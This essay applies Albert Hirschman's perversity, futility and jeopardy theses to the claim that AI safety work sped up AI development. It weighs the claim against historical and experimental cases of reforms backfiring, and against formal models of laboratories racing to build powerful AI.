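# Hirschman's Perversity Thesis and the Claim That AI Safety Work Sped Up AI

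## Hirschman's three arguments against reform, and the charge against AI safety

The perversity thesis is the argument that a measure will have the opposite effect to the one its supporters intend. The claim that poor relief creates poverty is an example. The economist Albert O. Hirschman (1915–2012) named the argument in a 1988 lecture, and in his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) he traced it through two centuries of opposition to reform, starting with the French Revolution. Critics of AI safety now make the same kind of argument about AI safety work, which covers the research, organisations, public warnings and rules by which people try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. They say this work has brought powerful AI closer, because people who feared the technology helped to found, fund and equip the companies now racing to build it.

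A perversity claim can be true. Hirschman never denied that measures sometimes backfire, but he doubted that they do so nearly as often as people say. Judging a particular case requires knowing what the measure was for and what would have happened without it.

### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

Hirschman grew up in Berlin and left by train on 2 April 1933, aged 17, among the first exiles from Nazi rule (Alacevich 2021, *In praise of possibility*). He studied in Paris, London and Trieste, worked on the reconstruction of western Europe at the US Federal Reserve Board, advised Colombia's planning board in the 1950s, and then taught at Yale, Columbia, Harvard and the Institute for Advanced Study. By the mid-1980s American conservatives were attacking the welfare state with some success, and he began to study how their arguments worked. He presented his first results at the University of Michigan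 on 8 April 1988, in the Tanner Lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988).

The lecture starts from the sociologist T. H. Marshall's 1949 account of how western citizens won civil rights in the eighteenth century, the vote in the nineteenth, and rights to health, education and economic security in the twentieth. Hirschman observed that each advance provoked a fierce counterattack, even though most people at the time approved of its goal. Few people will listen to a case against liberty or against relieving the poor, so the opponents accepted the goal, sincerely or not, and argued that the reform would not reach it or would do too much harm on the way.

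Take a government that pays cash relief to poor households in order to reduce poverty.

Critics who make the perversity argument say the payments make more people poor, because some who could work will stop working to qualify. English critics of the Poor Laws said this for generations, and one essayist of 1833 called the laws "the arch-creator of distress". Hirschman compares him with the American political writer Charles Murray, who wrote in 1984, "We tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead."

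A critic who argues futility says that the payments will not reduce poverty because the money ends up with people who were never poor. Mises Review, which is hostile to Hirschman, describes this version as the claim that schemes for the poor mainly benefit the rich and middle classes. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (Sunstein, 2022) notes that the supposed winners in Hirschman's book include the administrators and social workers who run the programmes.

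A critic who argues jeopardy can accept that the payments reduce poverty but objects that they endanger something valuable already won, such as individual freedom or democratic government. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1939 that a government with the exclusive power to provide a service would have to use that power to coerce people. Hirschman thought jeopardy the most complicated of the three arguments and often the least convincing, since the audience usually has to weigh unlike things against each other. It is more persuasive when the critic can present the choice as one between old progress and new.

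Hirschman called people who make these arguments "reactionaries", usually in quotation marks, but added that anyone out of power may use them. Sunstein, a legal scholar who has applied the scheme to present-day policy, finds the arguments on the left as well as the right. So the label describes a form of argument that people who aren't conservatives can also use.

The label doesn't refute an argument either. The Mises reviewer objects, correctly as a point of logic, that even if Hirschman's history were entirely accurate, it wouldn't show whether any particular argument is sound. The history does support a weaker conclusion. If people make an argument almost by reflex in very different situations, then hearing it again is poor evidence that it is true, and the person making it should provide some facts. Sunstein comes to much the same view and recommends testing the claims. In his survey,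 the three theses sometimes have evidence behind them and often have none.

### Side costs, partial offsets and real reversals

Hirschman calls a measure's effect perverse only if it makes things worse "along the very dimension where there was supposed to be improvement." Falling short of the goal or having unexpected costs is not enough.

Hirschman gives compulsory seat belts as an example of a measure whose side effect falls short of perversity. Some drivers who feel safer may drive less carefully and have accidents they would otherwise have avoided. But he thought it quite unlikely that total deaths would rise, so a good part of the benefit would remain. This is a partial offset, a side effect that cancels only some of a measure's benefit.

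Invented numbers for the cash relief make the boundaries plain. Suppose the payments lift 100 households out of poverty.

- If 30 other households give up work and fall into poverty, the programme still leaves 70 fewer poor households. That is a partial offset.
- If 100 fall into poverty, the two effects cancel and the programme is futile.
- If 130 do, there are 30 more poor households than before, and the programme is perverse.
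- If taxes also rise to pay for it, that is a side cost. It may be a good reason to scrap the programme, but it sits on a different scale from the number of poor households and cannot make the programme perverse.

People often confuse these arguments. For example, the careless-driver effect is named after the economist Sam Peltzman, who published a study of car safety rules in 1975. Sunstein notes that Peltzman found futility rather than perversity, because the effect cancelled out the safety gain.

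A critic cannot consistently call one measure both perverse and futile, because the net change in poor households cannot be both zero and plus thirty. Hirschman remarked that this is why the two arguments generally come from different critics. Some critics do switch from one to the other, however. A post on the blog Waggish describes futility as a fallback position for when the claim that welfare makes people poorer has failed.

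Someone can legitimately make both the futility and perversity arguments only by applying them to different outcomes. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, whom Sunstein discusses, hold that small interventions aimed at individuals, such as calorie labels, do little about the problem and also drain support from larger reforms that would work. The first claim is a futility argument about the small intervention, and the second is a perversity argument about reform as a whole. Sunstein calls the second the "argument from distraction". He accepts that it could be true in a given case but finds the evidence for it very weak, and he points out that a small reform may equally well make a large one easier.

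### The reformers' own stock arguments

In a later article for The American Prospect, Hirschman wrote that reformers, his own side, have three habitual arguments that mirror the reactionary ones.

One argument for reform is that disaster is imminent, so we must act now regardless of the consequences. This deflects the perversity thesis, because a reform that might backfire looks like a small risk compared with certain disaster. Another is that history is on the reformers' side, which answers futility by claiming that the reform is inevitable and resistance is pointless. The last answers jeopardy by claiming that all reforms support each other, so a new one can only strengthen what earlier ones achieved.

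Hirschman ranked reformers' own arguments by how easily reformers could do without them. Warnings of imminent disaster, which he described as a kind of blackmail, were the easiest to give up. The claim that reforms support each other was the hardest, since two reforms sometimes do. Even so, he wanted reformers to look for conflicts before their opponents did. Someone convinced that a reform can have no costs is badly prepared when costs appear, and may end up sacrificing the things the reform was supposed to leave intact.

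### The charge against AI safety work

People raise all three of Hirschman's objections against AI safety. In The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), a columnist who supports regulation makes the futility argument, concluding that AI is definitely dangerous, that we should certainly try to regulate it, and that the attempt will probably fail. Accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as it can, make the jeopardy argument. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how different camps talk about AI risk, describes them as treating regulation as a threat to innovation and to geopolitical advantage.

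Applied to AI safety, the perversity thesis is the charge that powerful AI is arriving earlier because of the people who set out to make it safe. Two critics make this charge at length. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who writes about ideas of human extinction, makes it as an outsider to the field in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Remmelt Ellen has worked within the field, supporting research teams at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering it. Ellen describes the argument as a deliberate countercase and does not claim that it is balanced.

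AI safety work comes in four kinds, and the charge is different for each.

- Research is technical work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Ellen's charge is that by making AI models better behaved, researchers made them useful enough to sell, and the sales paid for faster development.
- Safety-minded companies are firms whose founders say they want to build powerful AI carefully. Torres and Ellen both charge that people afraid of a race started, funded and staffed the firms that are running it.
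- Public warnings include books, blogs, conferences and open letters. Torres's charge is that the people who warned about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine able to match people across the board) made the idea famous and drew in the people who went on to build it.
- Rules include laws and also the written policies in which companies state when they would hold back a model. Ellen's charge is that such policies make continued building look responsible and so help it to continue.

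Some of the people they accuse use the reformers' arguments. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked laboratories to pause training their largest models for at least six months because the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race". That is an argument from imminent danger. Hirschman thought most such dangers were imaginary, but we can't tell from the form of the argument whether this one is. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, speaks of a "race to the top" in which a company competes hard and pulls its rivals towards better safety practice. On this view, safety and commercial success support each other.

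According to Torres, many who fear AGI believe that someone will build it sooner or later, so it might as well be them. The reformers in Hirschman's account also thought something was inevitable, but it was their own reform rather than a danger. Believing that AGI is inevitable gives a founder a ready answer to the charge of acceleration, since the founder cannot have done much to speed up something that was coming anyway. The same belief limits the good the founder can claim to have done by being first.

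### When faster AI is the opposite of the aim

Most versions of the charge go straight from "safety work made AI come faster" to "safety work backfired". The second claim follows from the first only if the work was meant to slow AI down or buy time.

The pause letter had that aim. Torres explains that those who want a pause think it would give researchers more time to align AI, that is, to make its goals fit human values. If the letter had somehow made powerful AI arrive sooner, it would have been perverse in Hirschman's full sense, because researchers would have had less time instead of more.

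Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a model follow instructions reliably, and the method also attracts investment that speeds up the field. The researcher has achieved the aim, a model that does as people intend, but has left less time to prepare. The objection to this side effect is closer to jeopardy than to perversity, because the work succeeded but endangered something else worth having. It fits jeopardy a little loosely, since Hirschman had in mind threats to earlier reforms, and time to prepare is not something anyone had won. Similarly, a law that requires companies to test a model before release could still reduce harmful releases even if it sped up development.

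Whether the perversity charge applies to a company depends on what its founders promised. Speeding up the field does not reverse the aim of a firm that said only that its products would be safer, but a firm that said it did not want to speed up the field, as Anthropic did in 2023, can be judged against that statement.

One reply is that safety research ultimately aims to keep AI from causing a catastrophe, so if faster AI makes a catastrophe more likely, the research has worked against its real purpose. Sunstein saw that whether an effect counts as perverse in Hirschman's scheme depends on how abstractly one describes the goal, and that at a high enough level "jeopardy starts to look like perversity". His example is a policy that gets people to eat less. It succeeds if the goal is fewer calories, but it is perverse if the goal is welfare and people end up thinner and sadder.

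The reply is fair, but it brings in another premise. Let *d* be the amount by which a piece of research lowers the chance of catastrophe, *m* the number of months by which it brings powerful AI forward, and *r* the amount that each lost month adds to the chance. Measured against the broad aim, the research backfires only if

*m* × *r* > *d*.

Suppose the research lowers the danger by 2 percentage points (*d*) but brings AI three months sooner (*m*). If each lost month adds 0.2 points of danger (*r*), the loss is 0.6 points, and the research still lowers the danger by 1.4 points overall. If each lost month adds a full point, the loss is 3 points, and the research raises the danger by 1 point overall. Evidence that safety work sped up AI bears only on *m*. Showing that it made the world less safe also requires estimates of *d* and *r*, and people in the field disagree even about the sign of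 *r*, since some have argued that an earlier and more gradual arrival would be safer than a late and sudden one.

So the claim that AI safety work sped up AI is separate from the claim that it made AI less safe. Less safe AI is the opposite of what safety work aims for, but faster AI development is only the opposite of slower development, which a large part of that work never aimed for.

### What would have happened anyway

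The quantity *m* is also easy to get wrong. The net effect of an effort is the outcome with it minus the counterfactual, which is the outcome without it. Usually someone else would have done the same thing, perhaps later. The share of a result that others would have produced anyway is the replacement, and it has to be subtracted before anyone can assign credit or blame.

Suppose a safety-minded laboratory publishes a new training method in January 2028. Every company adopts it, and an AI system of a certain power arrives in January 2031. If nobody had ever found the method, the system would have arrived in January 2032. The method's gross contribution is therefore twelve months, and a critic could fairly say that the laboratory's invention brought powerful AI forward by a year.

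But suppose that a rival would have published the same method in April 2028. Without the laboratory, the system would then have arrived in April 2031. The laboratory's net effect is three months, because the rival would have supplied the other nine. Three months is an upper limit, since it assumes that engineers would have had no other useful work to do while they waited for the method.

The laboratory's net effect also depends on its other actions. If it also persuaded its rivals to spend two extra months testing before they moved to each new system, and this delayed the 2031 system by two months in all, the laboratory sped AI up by only one month. If the testing delayed the system by four months, the laboratory slowed AI down by a month, even though its method sped AI up and everyone can point to the paper.

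Torres argues that without the Singularity Summit, a conference co-founded by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI company DeepMind might never have got off the ground, "or at least not when it did". That qualification matters because the two possibilities imply very different effects. If DeepMind would never have existed, the conference may have changed the course of the industry. If the founders would have found their money elsewhere six months later, the conference brought one company's start forward by six months, and may have brought the arrival of powerful AI forward by even less.

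Replacement applies to benefits as much as to harms. Ellen rejects the founders' defence that someone else would soon have built the large models anyway, but she also argues that any company in the lead would have given its models much the same safety training, because customers and regulators would have demanded it. She therefore assumes low replacement for the models, which leaves the founders with the blame, and high replacement for the safety training, which removes the credit. Both assumptions could be true, since building a very expensive model and making it polite are different tasks, but each needs its own evidence. A critic who subtracts what would have happened anyway from the benefits but not from the harms will find that almost any effort backfired, and a defender who does the reverse will find that none did.

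Nobody can observe what would have happened without the effort. Sunstein notes that a randomised trial would settle whether small reforms crowd out large ones, but there is no such trial because history runs only once. The same problem applies to founding a company or publishing a book, where any estimate of the net effect depends on a judgement about what rivals, investors and governments would have done instead.

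## How often reforms backfire: Hirschman's cases and later trials

Researchers in other fields have sometimes been able to fairly compare outcomes with and without a reform, which nobody can do for AI safety work. Their results give a rough idea of how often a supposed backfire is real.

Before most of those studies existed, Hirschman proposed that reactionary thinkers appeal to the perverse effect widely and that it is unlikely to exist "in nature" to anything like the extent they claim. He gave the two propositions equal weight, but he spent most of his lecture on the first and only a few pages on the second, so he offered much less evidence for it.

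### From the Poor Laws to *Losing Ground*

Hirschman's longest example is English poor relief. From 1795, the Speenhamland system topped up low wages, mainly on farms. This kept the peace and maintained the food supply during the wars with Napoleon. Critics said it created the poverty it was supposed to relieve.

In 1834 Parliament acted on that argument. The New Poor Law made the workhouse the only form of public help, and its designers meant workhouses to be so unpleasant that nobody would choose them. Workhouses made inmates wear special clothing, separated them from their families and allowed the dead to be dissected. Disraeli told voters in 1837 that the Act "announces to the world that in England poverty is a crime", and Dickens published *Oliver Twist* over the following months. Protest was so strong in the north that officials there never fully applied the law.

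Hirschman thought that this experience discredited the perversity argument for decades, and that the argument's absence may help explain why later British welfare legislation passed fairly smoothly. The argument returned in the United States in 1971 in a more technical form. Jay Forrester, who simulated social systems on computers, wrote that social programmes sometimes "cause exactly the reverse of desired results", and the sociologist Nathan Glazer argued that state help weakens the families and churches that used to provide it. By 1984 Charles Murray, in *Losing Ground*, had returned to the simple incentive argument of the 1830s.

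All this supports the claim that people repeat the argument, but it doesn't establish whether poor relief created poverty, a question Hirschman said he would not discuss. The economic historian Mark Blaug did address it in *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New* (1963). He concluded that parishes topped up wages because wages were already low and winter work was scarce, so low wages led to relief rather than the reverse. By then, Parliament had acted on the untested claim that relief caused poverty, and the poor had suffered as a result.

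### Law 200

Hirschman checked one backfire claim himself. In 1936 Colombia passed a land reform, Law 200, partly to turn tenant farmers into owners. According to most local accounts, landowners responded by evicting their tenants, who became landless labourers.

Historians, journalists and politicians repeated this so automatically that Hirschman became suspicious. He went through the record for *Journeys toward Progress* (1963), his book on three long-running policy problems in Latin America, and came away certain that people had unjustly defamed the law and that it had several useful accomplishments. Conservatives and radicals had both told the story of its failure, because a moderate reform that made things worse suits people who want no reform as well as people who want a revolution.

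This is a historian's judgement from documents. The lecture gives no count of tenants who lost their land against tenants who gained it, and Hirschman had no similar country without the law for comparison. So Law 200 is decent evidence that a backfire story can become widely accepted without anyone checking it, and weaker evidence of the law's net effect. At the time, Hirschman blamed the habit on a Latin American "failure complex", for which he coined the word *fracasomania*. He later decided that this explanation was too local, after watching American conservatives do the same thing.

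### Why some benefit usually survives

Hirschman also drew on side effects in general to argue that perverse effects are rare. Some side effects are welcome, as when Adam Smith's self-interested merchants enrich the whole country, but people notice these less because nobody has to fix them. Some measures have hardly any side effects. For example, critics who say that benefits tempt people to qualify for them rarely mention disability payments, and Hirschman observed that people are unlikely to blind themselves for the money.

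When a side effect does reduce a policy's benefit, Hirschman expected some of the benefit to remain. For example, a government may devalue its currency to increase exports and reduce imports. Devaluation also raises prices at home, which offsets part of the gain, but he thought it unlikely to offset all of it.

Hirschman wrote that reforms are unlikely to backfire often, at least to the extent that policy-making is "a repetitive, incremental activity". Officials who work this way try something, see what happened and adjust it, so they have a good chance of noticing and correcting a tendency towards perversity.

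Hirschman relied on the same ability to adjust when he advised reformers not to worry too much in advance. In The American Prospect he described a memorandum from an American debate on a plan to deduct child support automatically from absent fathers' wages. The memorandum listed everything fathers might do in response: press for an abortion, take undeclared work, or move to another state under a new name. Hirschman thought the exercise was worth doing but pointed out that you can imagine a reaction without knowing much about how many people will have it. Some troubles will appear only later, which he found less alarming because the remedies will too. That is sensible advice for child support, where a legislature can amend the scheme the following year.

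### Boudon, Dunn and Shorten

The French sociologist Raymond Boudon, who had written a book on perverse effects, answered Hirschman in the journal *Le Débat* in 1992 with "La rhétorique est-elle réactionnaire?" (Is rhetoric reactionary?). As the title suggests, he objected that people of any political camp can use the same form of argument, so finding it in reactionary books doesn't make it reactionary.

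Hirschman and Boudon also meant different things by "perverse effect". Favre (1980), in *Nécessaire mais non suffisante*, explains that Boudon used the term for any unintended and unforeseen result of many individuals' combined behaviour. If drivers wearing seat belts take more risks, that is a perverse effect in Boudon's sense even when road deaths fall by a third, but in Hirschman's sense it is only a partial offset. So Boudon could find perverse effects everywhere and Hirschman very few without disagreeing about the facts. Critics of AI safety can confuse the two senses in the same way. Someone who shows that safety research had an unplanned effect on the speed of AI has found a perverse effect in Boudon's sense, but to find one in Hirschman's sense they must also show that it outweighed the benefit.

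Hirschman replied in the same issue with "L'argument intransigeant comme idée reçue" (The intransigent argument as received idea) and reused part of the reply in *The Rhetoric of Reaction — Two Years Later* (1993). By then he was criticizing people of any party who argue by formula. Meldolesi (2020), in *¡Finalmente, un manifiesto!*, recounts that Hirschman had already wanted to call the book *The Rhetoric of Intransigence* after writing its chapter on reformers' own stock arguments. Harvard University Press refused because it thought the average American wouldn't know the word "intransigence". The Italian, Brazilian and Mexican editions used the word in their titles.

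This is largely a concession to Boudon's point about politics, but it doesn't undermine Hirschman's claim about frequency, because an argument that every party uses can still be wrong most of the time.

The political theorist John Dunn (1991) pointed out in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman* that Edmund Burke, Hirschman's founding case, mainly argued that rebuilding the whole French state on democratic lines would destroy existing civil rights, not that civil rights would produce tyranny. Burke's argument is the jeopardy thesis. Dunn added that Burke was right in the short run.

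Shorten (2015) argues in *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered* that Hirschman described the wrong group. In Shorten's account, perversity, futility and jeopardy are the arguments of conservatives, who see any change as a gamble. Reactionaries are preoccupied with where they stand in history, and they appeal to indignation, decadence and conspiracy. When Burke laments that ten thousand swords did not leap from their scabbards to defend Marie-Antoinette, he invites readers to feel wronged along with her and makes no prediction about consequences. Shorten also faults Hirschman for treating these speakers as calculating, since people use rhetoric to persuade themselves as well as others.

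If Shorten is right, calling someone "reactionary" is a poor reply when they say that AI safety work backfired. They may just be cautious about change, which is sometimes justified. Whether it is justified in a given case depends on a kind of evidence that neither Hirschman nor his critics collected.

### Seat belts and the break-even sum

Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) is the usual starting point. He used American road deaths from 1947 to 1965 to project what would have happened without the federal safety standards of the later 1960s, which covered seat belts and other features. Compared with his projection, occupants were less likely to die in a crash, but there were more crashes and more pedestrian deaths, and total deaths were about the same.

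That is futility, as the previous section noted. A simple sum shows how much more it would have taken to reach perversity. Road deaths equal the number of crashes multiplied by the deaths per crash. If belts cut deaths per crash by a share *s*, total deaths rise only if crashes grow by a factor greater than

1 / (1 − *s*).

Suppose there are 1,000 crashes a year with 100 deaths, and seat belts halve the deaths per crash. If people drive as before, 50 die. If belted drivers become so careless that crashes rise by 30 percent, 65 die, which is still far fewer than 100. Belts would increase total deaths only if crashes more than doubled. The American road safety agency estimates that belts reduce the risk of death for people in the front seats of cars by about 45 percent. At that rate, crashes would have to rise by about 82 percent to cancel the benefit.

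Counting pedestrian deaths lowers the threshold, because a driver's belt doesn't protect pedestrians. If 20 of the original 100 deaths were pedestrians, halving the other 80 leaves 60 deaths in total, and crashes would have to rise by two-thirds to bring the total back to 100. That would still take a huge change in how people drive.

Peltzman's comparison was weak because he had only a projection from earlier years, and many other things changed on American roads after 1965. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav had a better comparison in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), because American states passed belt laws in different years. They followed all the states from 1983 to 1997 and could compare states that had just passed a law with states that had none. Higher belt use reduced total road deaths. The reduction was much smaller than the government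 had estimated, but they found no significant sign of more careless driving, including in deaths of people outside the cars, where it should have appeared.

Seat belts saved fewer lives than their promoters said, but they did not backfire. I expect this is common with safety measures, with critics correctly saying that the official estimate is too high but giving the wrong reason.

By the same arithmetic, weaker safety measures backfire more easily. A measure that halves deaths per crash backfires only if crashes more than double. One that cuts deaths per crash by a tenth backfires if crashes rise by a little over 11 percent, and one that cuts them by a hundredth backfires if crashes rise by about 1 percent.

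The same method works on the inequality in the previous section, where safety research backfires if *m* × *r* is greater than *d*. Dividing both sides by *r* shows that the research backfires if it brings powerful AI forward by more than *d*/*r* months. If it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and each lost month adds 0.2 points, the break-even is ten months. If it lowers the chance by only 0.2 points, the break-even is one month. These numbers are also invented, and nobody has good values for *d* or *r*. But a critic who believes that a piece of research backfired must believe that it brought powerful AI forward by more than the break-even, and can say by how many months.

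### Low pension defaults

Many American employers enrol new workers in a pension plan automatically and let them opt out, which gets far more people into the plan. In a 2014 article that Sunstein discusses, the law professors Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argued that automatic enrolment has often reduced total saving, because employers set the default contribution at only 3 percent of pay and workers who would have chosen a higher rate kept the default.

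Imagine 100 workers on equal pay.

| | Workers in the plan | Contributions | Total saved, as a share of the group's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers sign up themselves | 60 | All 60 pay 6% | 3.6% |
| Automatic enrolment, default 3% | 90 | 70 pay 3%, 20 pay 6% | 3.3% |

Fifty percent more people are saving, but the group saves less in total. It would save as much as before if the 90 participants contributed an average of 4 percent.

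Whether real plans fall below the break-even depends on the firm. James Choi, David Laibson, Brigitte Madrian and Andrew Metrick, in *For Better or for Worse* (2004), studied three companies and found that higher participation and lower contributions roughly cancelled out on average, but that many fewer workers ended up with nothing. The plans therefore had almost no effect for an employer that wanted to raise total saving, but clearly succeeded for one that wanted everybody to have some pension.

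Bubb and Pildes concluded that governments should make saving compulsory. Sunstein's general answer to objections of this kind is to design a better nudge. That is easy here, since the default could be set at 6 percent or rise each year. This is a very good example of Hirschman's condition, because the employer can see the contributions and the fault lies in one number that anyone can change.

### When corrections seemed to strengthen false beliefs

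For their 2010 paper *When Corrections Fail*, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave students mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some students, chosen at random, also read a paragraph correcting it. One article implied that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. About a third of the conservatives who read only the article believed this, compared with nearly two-thirds of those who also read the correction. Correcting the claim that tax cuts raise government revenue increased conservatives' belief in it by about the same amount.

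This became famous as the "backfire effect", and journalists and campaigners concluded that correcting people had little point or was even dangerous. But the first study had only 130 students, all from one university. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq test with different wording, the correction no longer made conservatives as a whole more likely to believe the false claim. A correction aimed at a belief common among liberals did not backfire either.

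Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. For *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), they ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and tested corrections on 52 polarised issues, where a backfire seemed most likely. They found no correction that reliably produced one, and people of every political leaning generally moved towards the facts.

Nyhan and Reifler accepted the result, and worked with Wood and Porter on a later study of false claims by Donald Trump. Corrections made his supporters' factual beliefs more accurate but hardly changed what they thought of him. This makes a reasonable case that correcting facts in order to move votes is futile. The perversity claim did not hold up, even though it came from a randomised experiment with a proper comparison group. People enjoy passing on surprising reversals, but those found in small samples often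 shrink when the study is repeated.

### Two reversals that held up

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey began giving teenagers frightening accounts of prison life to deter them from crime. A 1978 documentary, *Scared Straight!*, reported that almost all the teenagers it followed had stayed out of trouble, but it had no comparison group. The criminologist James Finckenauer followed teenagers who had attended and similar teenagers who had not, and found that 41 percent of those who attended committed new offences, against 11 percent of the others. His study included only 81 teenagers, and staff did not strictly follow the random assignment, so it is weak evidence on its own.

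Others ran similar trials elsewhere in the United States. Anthony Petrosino, Carolyn Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues found nine randomised trials with 946 participants in a review last updated in 2013. Across the seven trials with usable figures on reoffending, the visits raised the odds of a new offence by roughly 70 percent. If 40 in every 100 teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 53 would offend after one. The reviewers could not say why. Perhaps some teenagers admired the prisoners or took the visit as a dare, but the trials were not designed to find out.

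The other case is a Texas campaign that tried to make drivers more careful by showing the year's count of road deaths on electronic highway signs for one week each month. In *Can Behavioral Interventions Be Too Salient?* (2022), Jonathan Hall and Joshua Madsen compared the same stretches of road at the same times of day in weeks with and without the message. Crashes over the ten kilometres after a sign were about 4.5 percent higher when it showed the death count. They estimated that this meant about 2,600 extra crashes and 16 extra deaths a year, and suspected that the number distracted drivers when they most needed to concentrate.

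These reversals have three things in common. The researchers had a comparison group, so they knew roughly what would have happened without the reform. They measured the outcome the reform was meant to improve, offending in one case and crashes in the other. And that outcome got worse, whereas in the belt studies it improved by less than promised. Law 200 had no comparison group, and Peltzman did not find that the outcome got worse. Sunstein disagrees with Chater and Loewenstein about whether small reforms crowd out large ones, but their dispute has so far produced neither a comparison group nor evidence of a reversal.

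The death-count signs also fit the break-even calculation. Showing a death count probably does very little to improve driving, so a small distraction was enough to outweigh the benefit.

About a third of the suspected backfires here proved real, but that share can't be generalised, because researchers tested these measures because somebody already doubted them or because the result was striking. *RCTs to Scale* (2022), by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, offers a fairer sample. It covers all 126 trials that two American nudge units had run, published or not, involving 23 million people. The average nudge moved behaviour in the intended direction by 1.4 percentage points. Sunstein concludes from the wider literature that nudges only rarely aggravate the problem they were meant to solve, which is close to what Hirschman guessed in 1988.

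### Does AI safety work meet Hirschman's condition?

Nudge units do some of the most repetitive and incremental work in policy. A unit can send one version of a letter to half a city, check the results after three months and drop the letter if it didn't work. Hirschman's presumption that a reform won't backfire is strongest for this kind of policy, and only some AI safety work resembles it.

Training methods that make a model follow instructions come fairly close. Companies train new models often, can compare a model with and without the method, and can drop a method that makes behaviour worse. Testing rules and companies' written safety policies are similar because they can be revised, although changing a law takes longer. If one of these measures made models less safe in a direct and visible way, there is a reasonable chance that somebody would notice and correct it.

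Acceleration is much harder to notice than a rise in road deaths, because nobody can count the months by which a method brought powerful AI forward. An organisation that wanted to correct this mistake would get no signal that it had made one, and could do little if it did, because it cannot take back a method it has published.

Founding a company is even further from meeting the condition. The founders do it once, and then employees, investors and competitors will carry on even if the founders change their minds. A famous warning about the power of AI is similar, since its author can't choose who finds the idea exciting. These look less like seat belts and more like rebuilding an entire state, and the best-known prediction of this kind to come true, Burke's, was about a revolution.

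Detecting a mistake doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it either, though Hirschman largely assumed it would. By the time a cable channel launched the series *Beyond Scared Straight* in 2011, randomised trials had been finding for about three decades that such prison visits did harm. The visits made good television, and the people who ran them believed they worked. AI companies would have a stronger reason to ignore bad news about a safety method that also helped sell their products.

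If a piece of safety work fails the condition, we have one less reason to assume it didn't backfire, but no evidence that it did. Reversals are rare among measures like a revisable testing rule, so a critic who claims one should have to produce strong evidence. The record of nudges and seat belts provides very little evidence in either direction about the founding of a laboratory, so its defender can't rely on Hirschman's view that reversals are rare.

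## Formal arguments that safety work could raise risk or speed

When researchers can't run a trial, they can still model how developers would behave under stated assumptions. In some of these models, safety work raises the risk.

### Races between rival teams

Many of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and some maximum *M*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *E*, where *E* is the level of enmity between teams. When *E* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

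Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. One team then lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *x*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *x*/*M*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *E*), so each extra win gains it *sE*.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous by *x*, which costs the team something in the one case in *n* when it would have won anyway.

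The team stops cutting safety when *sEx*/*M* = *x*/*n*, which gives *s* = *M*/(*nE*). If *M* and *E* are both 1, then with two teams, each chooses a safety level of 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 1/5 and the chance is 80 percent.

In the next case, every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap *G*. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety more than *G* below the leader's level, *s*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *G* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *E*). The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than *G*/*E*, so the leader must keep its safety at or below *G*/*E* to stay ahead. For two teams with *M* at 1, the average gap is 1/3, and if *E* is also 1, the chance of disaster averages 67 percent. Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because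 a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals (*E* = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Milder rivals (*E* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Two kinds of safety work could do harm in a race like this. Public tests that rank AI models let companies see how close their rivals are, and a new company founded out of concern for safety adds a team to the race. But other measures safety advocates ask for, such as building trust between rivals or merging projects, reduce the danger.

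The result about information depends most on how much a team can gain by cutting corners. When *M* is large, skill decides the race and teams have little reason to skimp on safety. Later work reached a different answer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports an earlier finding by Emery-Xu and others that making capabilities public usually reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

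The result about extra teams has held up better. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have.

Gan assumes that three racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability, need 18 months to reach the goal and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The last two figures are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each laboratory then accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes at least 8.3 percent of hazard, meaning the danger added up over the months. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that threshold. Under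 a common rule that bound every laboratory, the threshold would be 0.25 percent.

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories and 81 percent with four. The model assumes that the industry's total hazard at any given pace stays the same as laboratories join, so the whole increase comes from faster racing.

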